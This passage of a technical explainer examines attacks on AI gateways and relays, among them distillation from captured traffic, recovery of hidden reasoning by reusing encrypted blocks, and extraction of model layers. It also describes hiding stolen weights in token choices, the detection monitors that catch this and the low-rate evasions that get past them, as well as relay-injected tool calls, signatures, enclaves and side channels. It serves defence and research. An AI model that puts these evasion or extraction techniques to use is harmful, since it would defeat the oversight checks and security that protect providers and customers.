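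Copying other people's traffic is also harder to notice. Anthropic looks for large numbers of similar prompts aimed at one ability, and for accounts that share payment methods or send requests at coordinated times. A thief who only copies traffic passing through a gateway sends no prompts, so these checks can't detect the theft and Anthropic has no account to ban.

Captured traffic is useful in itself because it comes from real work. Because a coding agent resends its history with each request, a captured session often shows the task, the model's attempt and whether the build then succeeded. A lab could train its own model on the successful sessions and turn the tasks into exercises for it.

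However, an attacker who only captures traffic can't choose the questions. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek, one of the three labs, had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria to guide another model's training. Captured traffic would contain few requests like that. An attacker could send them through the compromised gateway, but they would reach the model's servers, where the developer could look for the same suspicious patterns.

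An intruder in the developer's own front end, unlike one in a relay, might also get data that the provider never returns to customers. For example, the GPU servers may send the front end the probabilities of several candidate tokens, which it removes before replying. These probabilities are useful for distillation because they show how likely the teacher model was to produce other tokens instead.

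### How much ability carries over

*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) compared distillation with reinforcement learning, using the same mathematics questions for both. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems many times and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone in almost every case, but distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat both.

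The researchers explain this with a measure called pass@k, the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts. Distillation improved first-attempt accuracy less than reinforcement learning did, but it improved pass@k more when k was large. The student model had learned to find solutions it had rarely found before, and reinforcement learning then made it find them more reliably. Captured answers may therefore be more useful to a lab that can train its model further than to someone who can only train a model to imitate them.

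Reinforcement learning also weakens some defences. Antidistillation sampling alters a teacher's answers so that they make poor training data. Javaheri and colleagues tested it at strengths that cut the teacher's own performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. The altered answers held the students back at first, but after reinforcement learning, those trained at the two lower strengths had almost caught up with a student trained on normal answers.

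The researchers could run the combined training only on students with up to 3 billion weights, and tested only mathematics. Their results show that distillation can give a small model a better start, but not how close a large student could get to a current commercial model, particularly in long agent tasks.

### Encrypted reasoning blocks

Many models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. This reasoning helps a student model more than the answer alone, because it shows the intermediate steps. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz et al., 2026) cites an experiment with 10,000 prompts to GPT-5.4 mini. A student trained only on the answers scored 68.4% on a mathematics test, while one trained on approximate reconstructions of the reasoning scored 76.0%.

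Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hide the full reasoning from customers, partly for this reason. They return it as an encrypted block that the customer's software sends back with the next request. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* that the server keeps no lasting session for many API conversations, so the customer's software has to store the whole conversation, including the reasoning it can't read.

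In August 2026, Panfilov and colleagues reported that the providers hadn't tied these blocks to one session, user or model. Anyone who had a block could send it from another account to a different model of the same provider, with some exceptions (for instance, other Claude models didn't accept blocks from Claude Fable 5). The researchers sent blocks to a cheaper, less protected model, and the provider's servers decrypted them for that model. They then got the model to write out the contents. They didn't have to break the encryption or persuade the stronger model to reveal anything.

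Panfilov and colleagues checked the recovered text by comparing its length with the number of reasoning tokens the provider had reported. In a summary published by the security company Snyk, they give a median ratio of 1.00 for all three providers, and 82% to 89% of the texts were within 5% of the original length. Matching lengths don't prove that every word was right, but the researchers also decoded 315,320 blocks from agent sessions that people had published online and found 182 credentials in them.

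An attacker who had logged customers' encrypted blocks at a gateway or relay could have had them decoded later from an ordinary account. Panfilov and colleagues estimated that decoding 10,000 long blocks would cost about $720.

Green had reported in May that blocks could be reused outside their original context, but according to Panfilov and colleagues, the providers didn't acknowledge a security problem at the time. The attacks stopped working after the second report. The Snyk summary describes the main fix as stricter validation, for example by including session information in the data the provider checks. A block is then valid only in its own conversation and for the model that produced it.

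The fix makes old logs much less useful, but a gateway attacker can still add messages to a live conversation. The main obstacle is that the model is trained not to repeat its reasoning. If the developer's own front end receives the reasoning as plain tokens and encrypts it afterwards, an intruder there may be able to read it directly. Encrypting the reasoning on the GPU servers would prevent this.

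Hiding the reasoning may also protect less than providers hope. Javaheri and colleagues took the reasoning summaries that customers can see, had a weak model expand them into full-length reasoning, and trained a small student model on the result. After reinforcement learning, that student did about as well as one trained on the complete reasoning of Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5 mini.

### The allegations of 2026

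Anthropic published its accusations in February. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

The US government soon made similar claims. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports an April memo in which Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused groups, mostly based in China, of using proxy accounts to extract the abilities of American models. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun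 and Z.AI, and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy. By then Anthropic had described attacks from seven Chinese labs and linked the largest to Alibaba, according to a report carried by ThePrint.

China's commerce ministry rejected the advisory. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson calls distillation a neutral and common technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models. Anthropic, too, describes distillation as generally legitimate. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether the labs broke access rules and how much they gained by it.

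Independent evidence supports part of the American account. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output for training. Panfilov and colleagues also found that Moonshot's Kimi-K3 shifted towards Claude's style when they started it off with a few words of Claude's hidden reasoning, while some other models showed no comparable effect. This result fits the claim that Kimi-K3 learned from Claude's output, but it doesn't show how Moonshot got the text or how much the training helped.

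The accusers have commercial and political interests, and they haven't published the account records behind their claims. In February, Anthropic alleged that labs had bought access through false accounts and resellers, not that they had broken into a gateway. It said one network of resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers. Such a network could sell a lab the other customers' conversations without sending the model any extra requests, although Anthropic doesn't report that any did.

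### Calculating weights from outputs

An attacker can also treat the model as a set of equations and solve for some of the weights. At each step, the model's final layer turns a list of d internal numbers, h, into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

z = W × h

W is a table of weights with one row for each token and d columns. Every list of scores is a combination of these columns, and d is usually much smaller than the number of tokens in the vocabulary, so the lists can't vary freely. If an attacker collects more than d complete lists from varied prompts, the attacker can use standard linear algebra to find d and the space that the columns span. This gives the attacker W × G, where G is an unknown d × d table. The attacker can't determine G from the scores, because a model with W × G as its final layer and suitably adjusted internal numbers would produce the same scores.

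Carlini, Paleka and colleagues did this with commercial models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). For less than $20, they recovered the whole final layer of OpenAI's ada and babbage models, apart from an ambiguity of this kind, and found that d was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. They also found the exact d of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its final layer would cost less than $2,000.

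The final layer is a small part of a large model. Suppose a model has 500 billion weights, a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens and a hidden dimension, d, of 8,192. Its final layer has 131,072 × 8,192 weights, or about 1.07 billion, which is about 0.2% of the total. The method doesn't extend directly to the other layers, because they include steps that aren't simple multiplication and the attacker never sees the numbers that pass between them.

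*Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) reports that by November 2024 researchers had also recovered hidden prompts and the method a model uses to pick its tokens. These too are isolated components. The paper works toward a theory of stealing whole models, but starts with far simpler models, such as the hidden Markov models of early language processing. The campaigns alleged in 2026 used the same API differently, to collect answers as training data.

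Controlling a gateway would help an attacker with such calculations mainly by removing the cost and usage limits. The attacker would still need scores, or enough probabilities to work them out. If the GPU servers choose each token and send only that token, the gateway never receives the scores.

### Carrying stolen weights out through the answers

Suppose the attacker does control a GPU server, but its only route to the internet is through the front end. If the network lets the server send any kind of data to the gateway, an attacker who controls both can move a terabyte in 800 seconds over a link of 10 gigabits a second. An operator can prevent this by letting only answers pass from the server to the gateway.

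The attacker could then hide the weights in the answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studies this threat. When several next words are plausible, malicious code on the server picks one based on the data being sent. For example, "large" could stand for 0 and "big" for 1. An accomplice in the gateway can collect the answers to everyone's requests, whereas one with an ordinary account receives only the answers to their own.

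One terabyte is 8 trillion bits. A token from a vocabulary of 131,072, or 2¹⁷, can carry at most 17 bits:

8,000,000,000,000 / 17 ≈ 470 billion tokens

At 17 bits per token, the answers would be random strings, which any customer would notice. Answers that still read normally can carry far fewer bits per token. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) reports that one type of attack hid between 0.10 and 0.18 bits in each token in tests, and a stealthier type hid 0.05 bits or less.

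| Bits hidden in each token | Tokens needed for 1 terabyte | At 10 billion tokens a day | At 500 billion tokens a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 470 billion | 47 days | 23 hours |
| 0.18 | 44 trillion | 12 years | 3 months |
| 0.03 | 267 trillion | 73 years | 18 months |

These times assume that the attacker can use every answer. Compressing each weight from 16 bits to 4 would cut the times to a quarter and might reduce the stolen model's quality only slightly.

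An operator can use these numbers to set a daily limit on how much data may leave the weight-holding tier. The limit has to allow for customers' real answers, so a busy service can't make it very low. The operator also has to enforce it outside the gateway. An attacker who controls both the gateway and a GPU server could invent requests, have the server answer them with 17 bits of stolen data per token, and discard the answers before any customer saw them. If the gateway kept the only count, the attacker could leave those tokens out.

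### Checking that an answer came from the model

Rinberg and colleagues propose checking the answers on a separate, trusted server. A model gives each possible next token a score l. Many serving programs divide it by the temperature T, add a random offset g, and choose the token with the highest total:

chosen token = the token i with the highest lᵢ / T + gᵢ

The offsets come from a number called the seed. With the same prompt, weights and seed, the trusted server should choose the same token. If malicious code chose a different token to carry data, the tokens won't match. The check takes relatively little computing time, because a server can typically process finished text three to ten times as fast as it can generate it.

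Rounding differences between machines also cause mismatches, usually where two tokens have almost the same total. An attacker can try to hide among these mismatches. In tests of four open models, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues found that honest servers differed from the trusted one on 0.4% to 1.75% of tokens, and 41% to 87% of answers contained at least one mismatch.

Rinberg and colleagues estimated that, on one model with 30 billion weights, their check would leave an attacker less than 0.5% of the channel's capacity. At that rate, stealing a terabyte of weights through a terabyte of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

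Their method grades single tokens and leaves the operator to decide when to raise an alarm. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tried the obvious rule, which is to raise one at the first token graded as dangerous. It missed every attack in which the thief didn't know the seed, and it gave false alarms on every honest stream in the same tests. They replaced it with a score that builds up over many answers. The score starts at 1, and each answer multiplies it by:

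1 + λ × (A − q)

A is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 otherwise, q is an upper estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ sets how much weight the answer gets. With q = 0.1 and λ = 5, a suspicious answer multiplies the score by 5.5 and a clean one halves it. A single score would pass the alarm level of 200 after four suspicious answers in a row. The researchers average seven scores, each with a different threshold for calling a mismatch suspicious. As long as honest traffic resembles the traffic used to set q, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts.

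This rule caught every attack by a thief who didn't know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers. A thief who knows the seed can limit the changes to tokens where the two best totals are almost equal, so that they look like rounding. The rule caught such a thief at 0.026 bits per token on one model, but failed to catch one at 0.030 bits per token within 250 answers on another.

At that rate, extracting a terabyte takes many years, or 18 months on a very busy service, and the model may be out of date by then. But extracting a 256-bit encryption key takes only about 8,500 tokens, which might fit in a few answers. A thief who can already download an encrypted copy of the weights from a storage account needs only the key.

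The checks fail if they run only in the compromised tier. An attacker who controls the gateway can withhold the answers that carry data from the trusted server, substitute answers that will pass, or ignore the alarm. The operator therefore has to copy answers for checking as they leave the GPU servers, and block any other way out of those servers.

### Moving from the gateway to the weights

An attacker could get from the token-only tier to the weights through shared credentials, such as cloud keys stored on the gateway, or through administrative access. If the system that installs software on the gateway also manages the GPU servers, an attacker who controls that system controls both.

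Third, a crafted request could exploit a flaw in the program that reads input on the GPU servers and run the attacker's code there. The servers have to process whatever the gateway sends, including prompts, images and settings. The attacker at NEAR AI ran code on an inference server through a flaw in its serving program.

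## Encryption, attestation and signed answers

Some protections run on the customer's machine without help from the relay or the model provider. One is a command policy, a list of what an agent may do. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* tested a policy that allowed a tool call only if every web domain and package name in it was on an approved list. The policy stopped between 31% and 44% of the malicious calls, depending on how the relay had inserted them. It could not stop a call that named no domain or package, such as an edit that put a bug into the programmer's code. Between 30% and 44% of the calls it blocked were harmless.

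In the same study, a second model reviewed each call before the agent ran it. The four models tested as reviewers stopped 39% to 64% of the malicious calls. The reviewers connected directly to their providers, bypassing the relay. But a programmer who can reach a reviewer directly can often reach the main model directly too, and then doesn't need the relay.

Liu and colleagues tested a stricter policy that blocks anything it can't approve. According to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, it stopped every injected call in their synthetic test and wrongly blocked 1% of harmless ones. An attacker who knew about the policy got past it every time. A screen for unusual answers caught 89% of the plain injections but only about half of the evasive ones.

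Text detectors do even worse when the attacker changes code. Luo and colleagues set several detectors to flag at most 5% of unaltered answers. The best one, which uses a language model to measure how predictable a text is, caught 30% of the altered solutions on APPS and 9% of the altered Django fixes. The relay had asked the same model to rewrite the text around each change, so the style offered little evidence of tampering.

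The customer's machine can inspect only the answer it receives. If a relay sends text the model could plausibly have written, checking that text can't prove whether the model wrote it.

Liu and colleagues tested an append-only log, which lets software add records but not change or delete them. After an attack, a company could use one to find every machine that received a malicious command. But the log holds only the delivered version of each answer, and customers usually know only the first relay in a chain, as Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* points out.

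Customers can protect their secrets more reliably by keeping them out of the text. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a vault that does this. The agent asks for a connection by name, such as GitHub, and the vault adds the credential to the outgoing request. The credential never enters the conversation, so the model's gateway can't read it. The vault passed all 16 security checks in a small test by its own makers. For example, the agent's code could use GitHub but couldn't find the credential in its environment variables or in 12 common file locations. A forged tool call could still misuse the connection, for instance by deleting a repository if the credential allows that.

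### What a provider has to sign

To know that an answer is unchanged, the customer needs proof that only the provider could have made, such as a digital signature. The provider computes the signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The check fails if even one character of the signed data changes.

Flores (2026), in *The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register*, a draft internet standard modelled on email authentication, proposes signing several things together:

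| Signed item | What a relay could do without it |
|---|---|
| The answer | Rewrite it |
| A hash of the request that the provider received | Change the question and pass back a genuine answer to the changed version |
| The model's name | Use a cheaper model without saying so |
| A random number from the customer, and the time | Pass off an old answer as a new one |

The customer's software keeps the random number and a hash of its request. When the answer arrives, the software checks the signature with the provider's public key and compares the signed number and hash with the ones it kept. The furniture shop's hashes would differ if someone had deleted the system prompt or changed £50 to £500. Flores's design reports a mismatch but doesn't reject the answer, because some relays add instructions with the customer's consent.

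A relay could remove the signature, so the customer has to know in advance that there should be one. In Flores's design, the provider publishes its signing policy, partly through the domain name system. Luo and colleagues instead build the policy and public key into the checking program that the customer installs. This works only if the customer gets that program from somewhere the relay doesn't control.

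Honest relays can also break signatures. NanoGPT, a reseller, normally rebuilds replies that it doesn't stream, so they no longer match the signed receipt unless the customer asks for an exact copy. Luo and colleagues designed a system called sign-c to tolerate this. It signs only the parts of the answer that an agent acts on, which are the tool calls and the reason the answer ended, and it first puts them into a standard form so that spacing and field order don't matter. The signed message is:

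b = (session, turn, H(request), H(tool calls and end reason))

In tests, sign-c rejected all 353 altered APPS solutions and all 58 altered Django fixes. In another test, it accepted all 694 honest answers. It added about 3 milliseconds to answers that typically took 17.8 seconds. The tests didn't cover answers that a relay had reassembled from a stream.

Because sign-c doesn't sign ordinary prose, a relay could still insert a promise of a refund into the answer the shop's customer sees. Flores's draft has the opposite gap for streamed answers, since its two example formats cover the text but not tool calls, a serious omission for coding agents.

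Streaming causes a further difficulty, because an agent may run a tool call before the whole answer has arrived. *AEX* deals with this by linking the pieces of an answer in a chain. Let hᵢ be a hash of piece i and its position:

chain₀ = H(request hashes)

chainᵢ = H(chainᵢ₋₁, hᵢ)

If a relay changes, drops or reorders a piece, every later value in the chain changes. The provider can sign a value partway through, so the agent can verify the pieces it has received before acting on them.

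The format of the signed data also matters. Eigen Labs' *Verify Signature* describes a signature over a network number, the model's name, the prompt and the output, joined with no separators. If the format works as described, a relay could move text from the prompt to the output without invalidating the signature. Suppose a customer asks "Is this package safe?" and the relay adds "Yes." to the end of the question. The provider signs the longer question together with the model's answer. The relay then moves "Yes." to the start of the answer. The joined text is unchanged, so the signature still passes. Flores's format prevents this by labelling each item and including the answer's length.

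### Who signs answers, and where

Eigen Labs and the hosting company Phala both document signed answers, although in August 2026 Flores knew of no provider that signed its responses. Phala's receipts contain hashes of the request and response, which customers can compare with their own copies. The largest developers don't seem to offer signed answers. The software vendor Airia reports in its blog post *Your AI Gateway Is a Skeleton Key* that OpenAI doesn't sign its API responses and that Anthropic signs only blocks of the model's reasoning.

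Signing answers would help against an intruder in the developer's own front end only if the developer kept the key on the servers that hold the weights, or on a separate machine that gets the answers directly from them. If the gateway signed the answers instead, an intruder who controlled it could make it sign altered ones.

A component that legitimately changes an answer after it is signed, such as a filter that removes unsafe passages, would break the signature. *AEX* lets each approved component sign a record that links what it received to what it passed on. An intruder in an approved component could still make a harmful change, but the record would show which component made it.

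None of this hides the text. A gateway can read a signed answer as easily as an unsigned one.

### How AEGIS seals a relay

Encryption can stop a relay's operator from reading the text, but a program has to decrypt the text before forwarding it to an ordinary provider. In AEGIS, a relay built by Xie and colleagues, that program runs in an enclave, an area of the machine that hardware isolates even from the machine's operator.

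Customers need to know what is running in the enclave before they send anything. When the enclave starts, the platform computes a hash of its program, called a measurement. The platform can then issue an attestation, a signed statement containing the measurement. The attestation proves which program is running, but someone has to read the source code to check that the program is trustworthy.

The operator of AEGIS publishes the code and a build recipe that always gives the same result. A customer, or the customer's coding agent, can read the code, build it and compare the measurements. The operator also records each release in a public append-only log, which makes it hard to show one customer a different version from the one everyone else sees.

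A request then goes through these steps:

1. A small program on the customer's machine sends the enclave a new random number.
2. The enclave returns an attestation containing the measurement, the random number and a hash of the connection's certificate.
3. The customer's program checks all three, along with the platform's signature. It sends the encrypted request only if everything is correct.
4. The enclave asks the operator's ordinary machine which account to use, and receives a provider key and the name of a destination.
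5. The enclave looks up that name in a list fixed in its own program, so the operator can't supply a different address. It forwards the request without changing it.
6. The enclave returns the provider's answer unchanged and reports the token counts to the ordinary machine for billing.

The provider keys stay on the ordinary machine, so an intruder there can still steal them.

Xie and colleagues tried the four attack classes from Liu and colleagues on an ordinary relay and on AEGIS. All four succeeded on the ordinary relay. All four failed on AEGIS, even when a conditional attack's condition was met, because the operator had no readable answer to change.

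The code that handles the text is only 851 lines long. To test whether such a small program is easy to audit, the researchers planted ten flaws in a simplified version. Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight, and neither reported a flaw in the clean version. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because a dishonest operator could hide a flaw more carefully than the researchers did.

AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to small requests. The same relay program outside an enclave added 3.7 milliseconds, so the protection itself added about 2 milliseconds. The total delay rose to 52 milliseconds for a 1-megabyte request and 183 milliseconds for a 4-megabyte one. Most model calls take much longer than these delays.

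These results assume that the enclave hardware works, that nobody can obtain a false certificate for the provider's address, and that the provider is honest. Researchers have broken some enclave designs by exploiting flaws in the processor. The provider's own gateway still decrypts the request, so AEGIS protects customers from a dishonest relay but not from an intruder in a model developer's front end.

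### Encrypting text all the way to the model

To hide text from the developer's own gateway, the customer has to encrypt it for the servers that hold the weights. *Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré, 2025) proposes a protocol for this. The customer's machine and the remote enclave agree on a temporary key, and the enclave proves that it is using a genuine NVIDIA H100 GPU in confidential mode. Both sides then encrypt and sign each message and include a single-use number, so that an attacker in between can't read, alter or replay it.

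Phala sells a service that applies similar ideas. Its customers can check an attestation before sending a prompt, then open a connection tied to a key that the attestation covers. The connection still ends at a gateway, but customers can verify which code that gateway runs. According to Phala's documentation, customers still have to trust Phala, the published code, and NVIDIA and Intel, which make the secure hardware.

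Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles some AI requests from the company's phones and computers, uses this approach in a mass-market product. The device encrypts each request for servers whose software it can verify, and the load balancers in front of those servers don't have the keys to decrypt it.

An intruder in a front end that carries only encrypted text can still count, delay or drop requests, and can cut off a single company. The router also needs some readable information. For example, sign-c's optional encryption layer leaves the model's name visible so that a relay can forward the request.

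Encryption also makes some optimizations harder. A router can't compare an encrypted prompt with the text each server has cached. The customer could label prompts to show which ones begin with the same words, but the labels would also show this to an intruder.

### What sizes and timing reveal

Encryption usually hides a message's content but not its length. If a server streams an answer one token at a time, an observer may be able to work out the length of each token. "The test is positive" could arrive in pieces of 3, 5, 3 and 9 characters, counting the spaces. "The test is negative" would give the same lengths, so an observer couldn't tell them apart by length alone. But the longer the answer, the fewer plausible texts fit the sequence.

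In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) trained language models to infer text from token lengths. The models accurately reconstructed 29% of an AI assistant's responses and identified the topic of 55%.

In *Whisper Leak* (2025), McDonald and Bar Or used packet sizes and timing to identify only the topic of a conversation, and tested this attack on 28 language models. They looked for conversations on a sensitive subject, such as money laundering, among 10,000 times as many others. For many of the models, they found 5% to 20% of the target conversations without false alarms. Padding the packets, sending tokens in groups and adding fake packets each made the attack less effective, but none stopped it.

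A relay's operator is in a better position than an outside eavesdropper because, as Xie and colleagues point out, it already handles every connection and can use its own provider accounts to collect answers and their lengths as training data. AEGIS doesn't hide lengths or timing. Its enclave could pad each piece of an answer to a standard size, which the operator couldn't switch off without changing the measurement, but the researchers left padding for future work. Padding added by the provider wouldn't be enough, because AEGIS repackages the answer before sending it to the customer.

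### Proving which model answered

Signing the model's name with each answer already makes it harder for a router to substitute one model for another. If a customer asks for an expensive model and the router sends the request to a cheap one, the signed answer will contain the cheap model's name, and the router can't forge the provider's signature to change it. Flores recommends signing the exact version, since a name that covers several versions proves only that one of them answered.

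A dishonest provider could sign a false model name, but the customer would have lasting evidence of the claim. Attestation can prove more if the measurement includes a hash of the weights. An 8-bit copy or an older version of the model would have a different hash, so one check could catch substitutes that statistical tests often miss even after hundreds of requests.

Cai and colleagues consider enclaves a promising way to prove which model is running, provided companies adopt them. They also discuss zero-knowledge proofs, which would let a provider prove that it ran the model correctly without revealing the weights. These proofs don't depend on special hardware, but they require a lot of extra computation for large models.

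A hash of the weights is most useful for open models, because anyone can download the weights and compute the expected value. Customers of a closed model must rely on the developer's published hash. It lets them check that they get the same weights as everyone else, which would expose an intruder who redirected one company's requests to a different model. The developer could still describe those weights dishonestly without customers being able to tell from the hash.

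The hash also doesn't cover the system prompt, the temperature or any extra instructions. Wu and colleagues note that methods that verify a model's computation don't by themselves protect the answer on its way to the customer. The enclave also has to sign or encrypt the answer with a key that the attestation covers.

### Why providers want readable text

The main objection to encrypting everything is that providers use readable text to bill customers, detect abuse and investigate faults. Billing is the easiest of these to do without readable text, since AEGIS bills using token counts.

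Abuse detection is harder. A provider can check a single conversation on the servers that hold the weights, where activation probes already run. But to find a distillation campaign, it may have to compare thousands of conversations from different accounts, and human reviewers need to read the suspicious ones. An enclave could release only the conversations it flags. Customers would then want to inspect the flagging rules, but publishing them would help abusers avoid being flagged.

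Encryption would also make faults harder to investigate. Privacy rules that limited engineers' access to conversations were one reason Anthropic took so long to find its routing error in 2025. Full encryption would have restricted that access even further.

A provider could move all these functions into the enclave, but each one adds code that customers have to trust. Xie and colleagues compared AEGIS with a similar open-source gateway that also chooses providers and handles payments inside its enclave. Counted the same way, AEGIS had 1,236 lines of code and the other gateway had 10,434. A complete model server contains far more code than either.

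More code means more possible flaws, and attestation doesn't remove them. The attacker at NEAR AI got in through a flaw in SGLang. An attestation could have confirmed that the server was running that version of SGLang, but it wouldn't have fixed the flaw. Each update also changes the measurement, so customers have to review the new code or trust someone else to approve it.

These objections apply much less to signatures, which leave the text readable. A developer could sign tool calls on the servers that hold the weights and continue to screen conversations. This would stop an intruder at the gateway from forging commands unnoticed, with few drawbacks. Full encryption makes more sense for customers whose text is sensitive enough to justify weaker abuse detection and slower repairs.

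The table below assumes that customers check every signature and attestation, that the provider signs the complete answer where the model weights are held, and that the enclaves work as intended.

| Attacker's power | Checks by the customer | Signed answers | Attested relay such as AEGIS | Encryption to an attested model server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steal stored provider keys | No protection | No protection | No protection in the current design | No protection for keys kept outside the enclave |
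| Read prompts and answers | A vault keeps credentials out of the text | No protection | Stops the relay's operator, but not an intruder at the provider | Stops both |
| Change the instructions | No protection | Reveals the change if the request hash is signed | Stops the relay's operator | Stops changes on the way |
| Rewrite answers or tool calls | Catches some changes | Reveals any change | Stops the relay's operator | Stops changes on the way |
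| Switch the model | Statistical tests catch some switches | Reveals a switch by the router if the exact version is signed | Stops the relay from changing the requested name | Reveals a switch if the weights are measured |
| Lift usage limits | No protection | No protection | No protection | Only if the model server enforces the limits |
| Delay or drop requests | Customer may notice | Customer may notice | Customer may notice | Customer may notice |
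| Learn from sizes and timing | No protection | No protection | No protection without padding | Padding reduces the leak |
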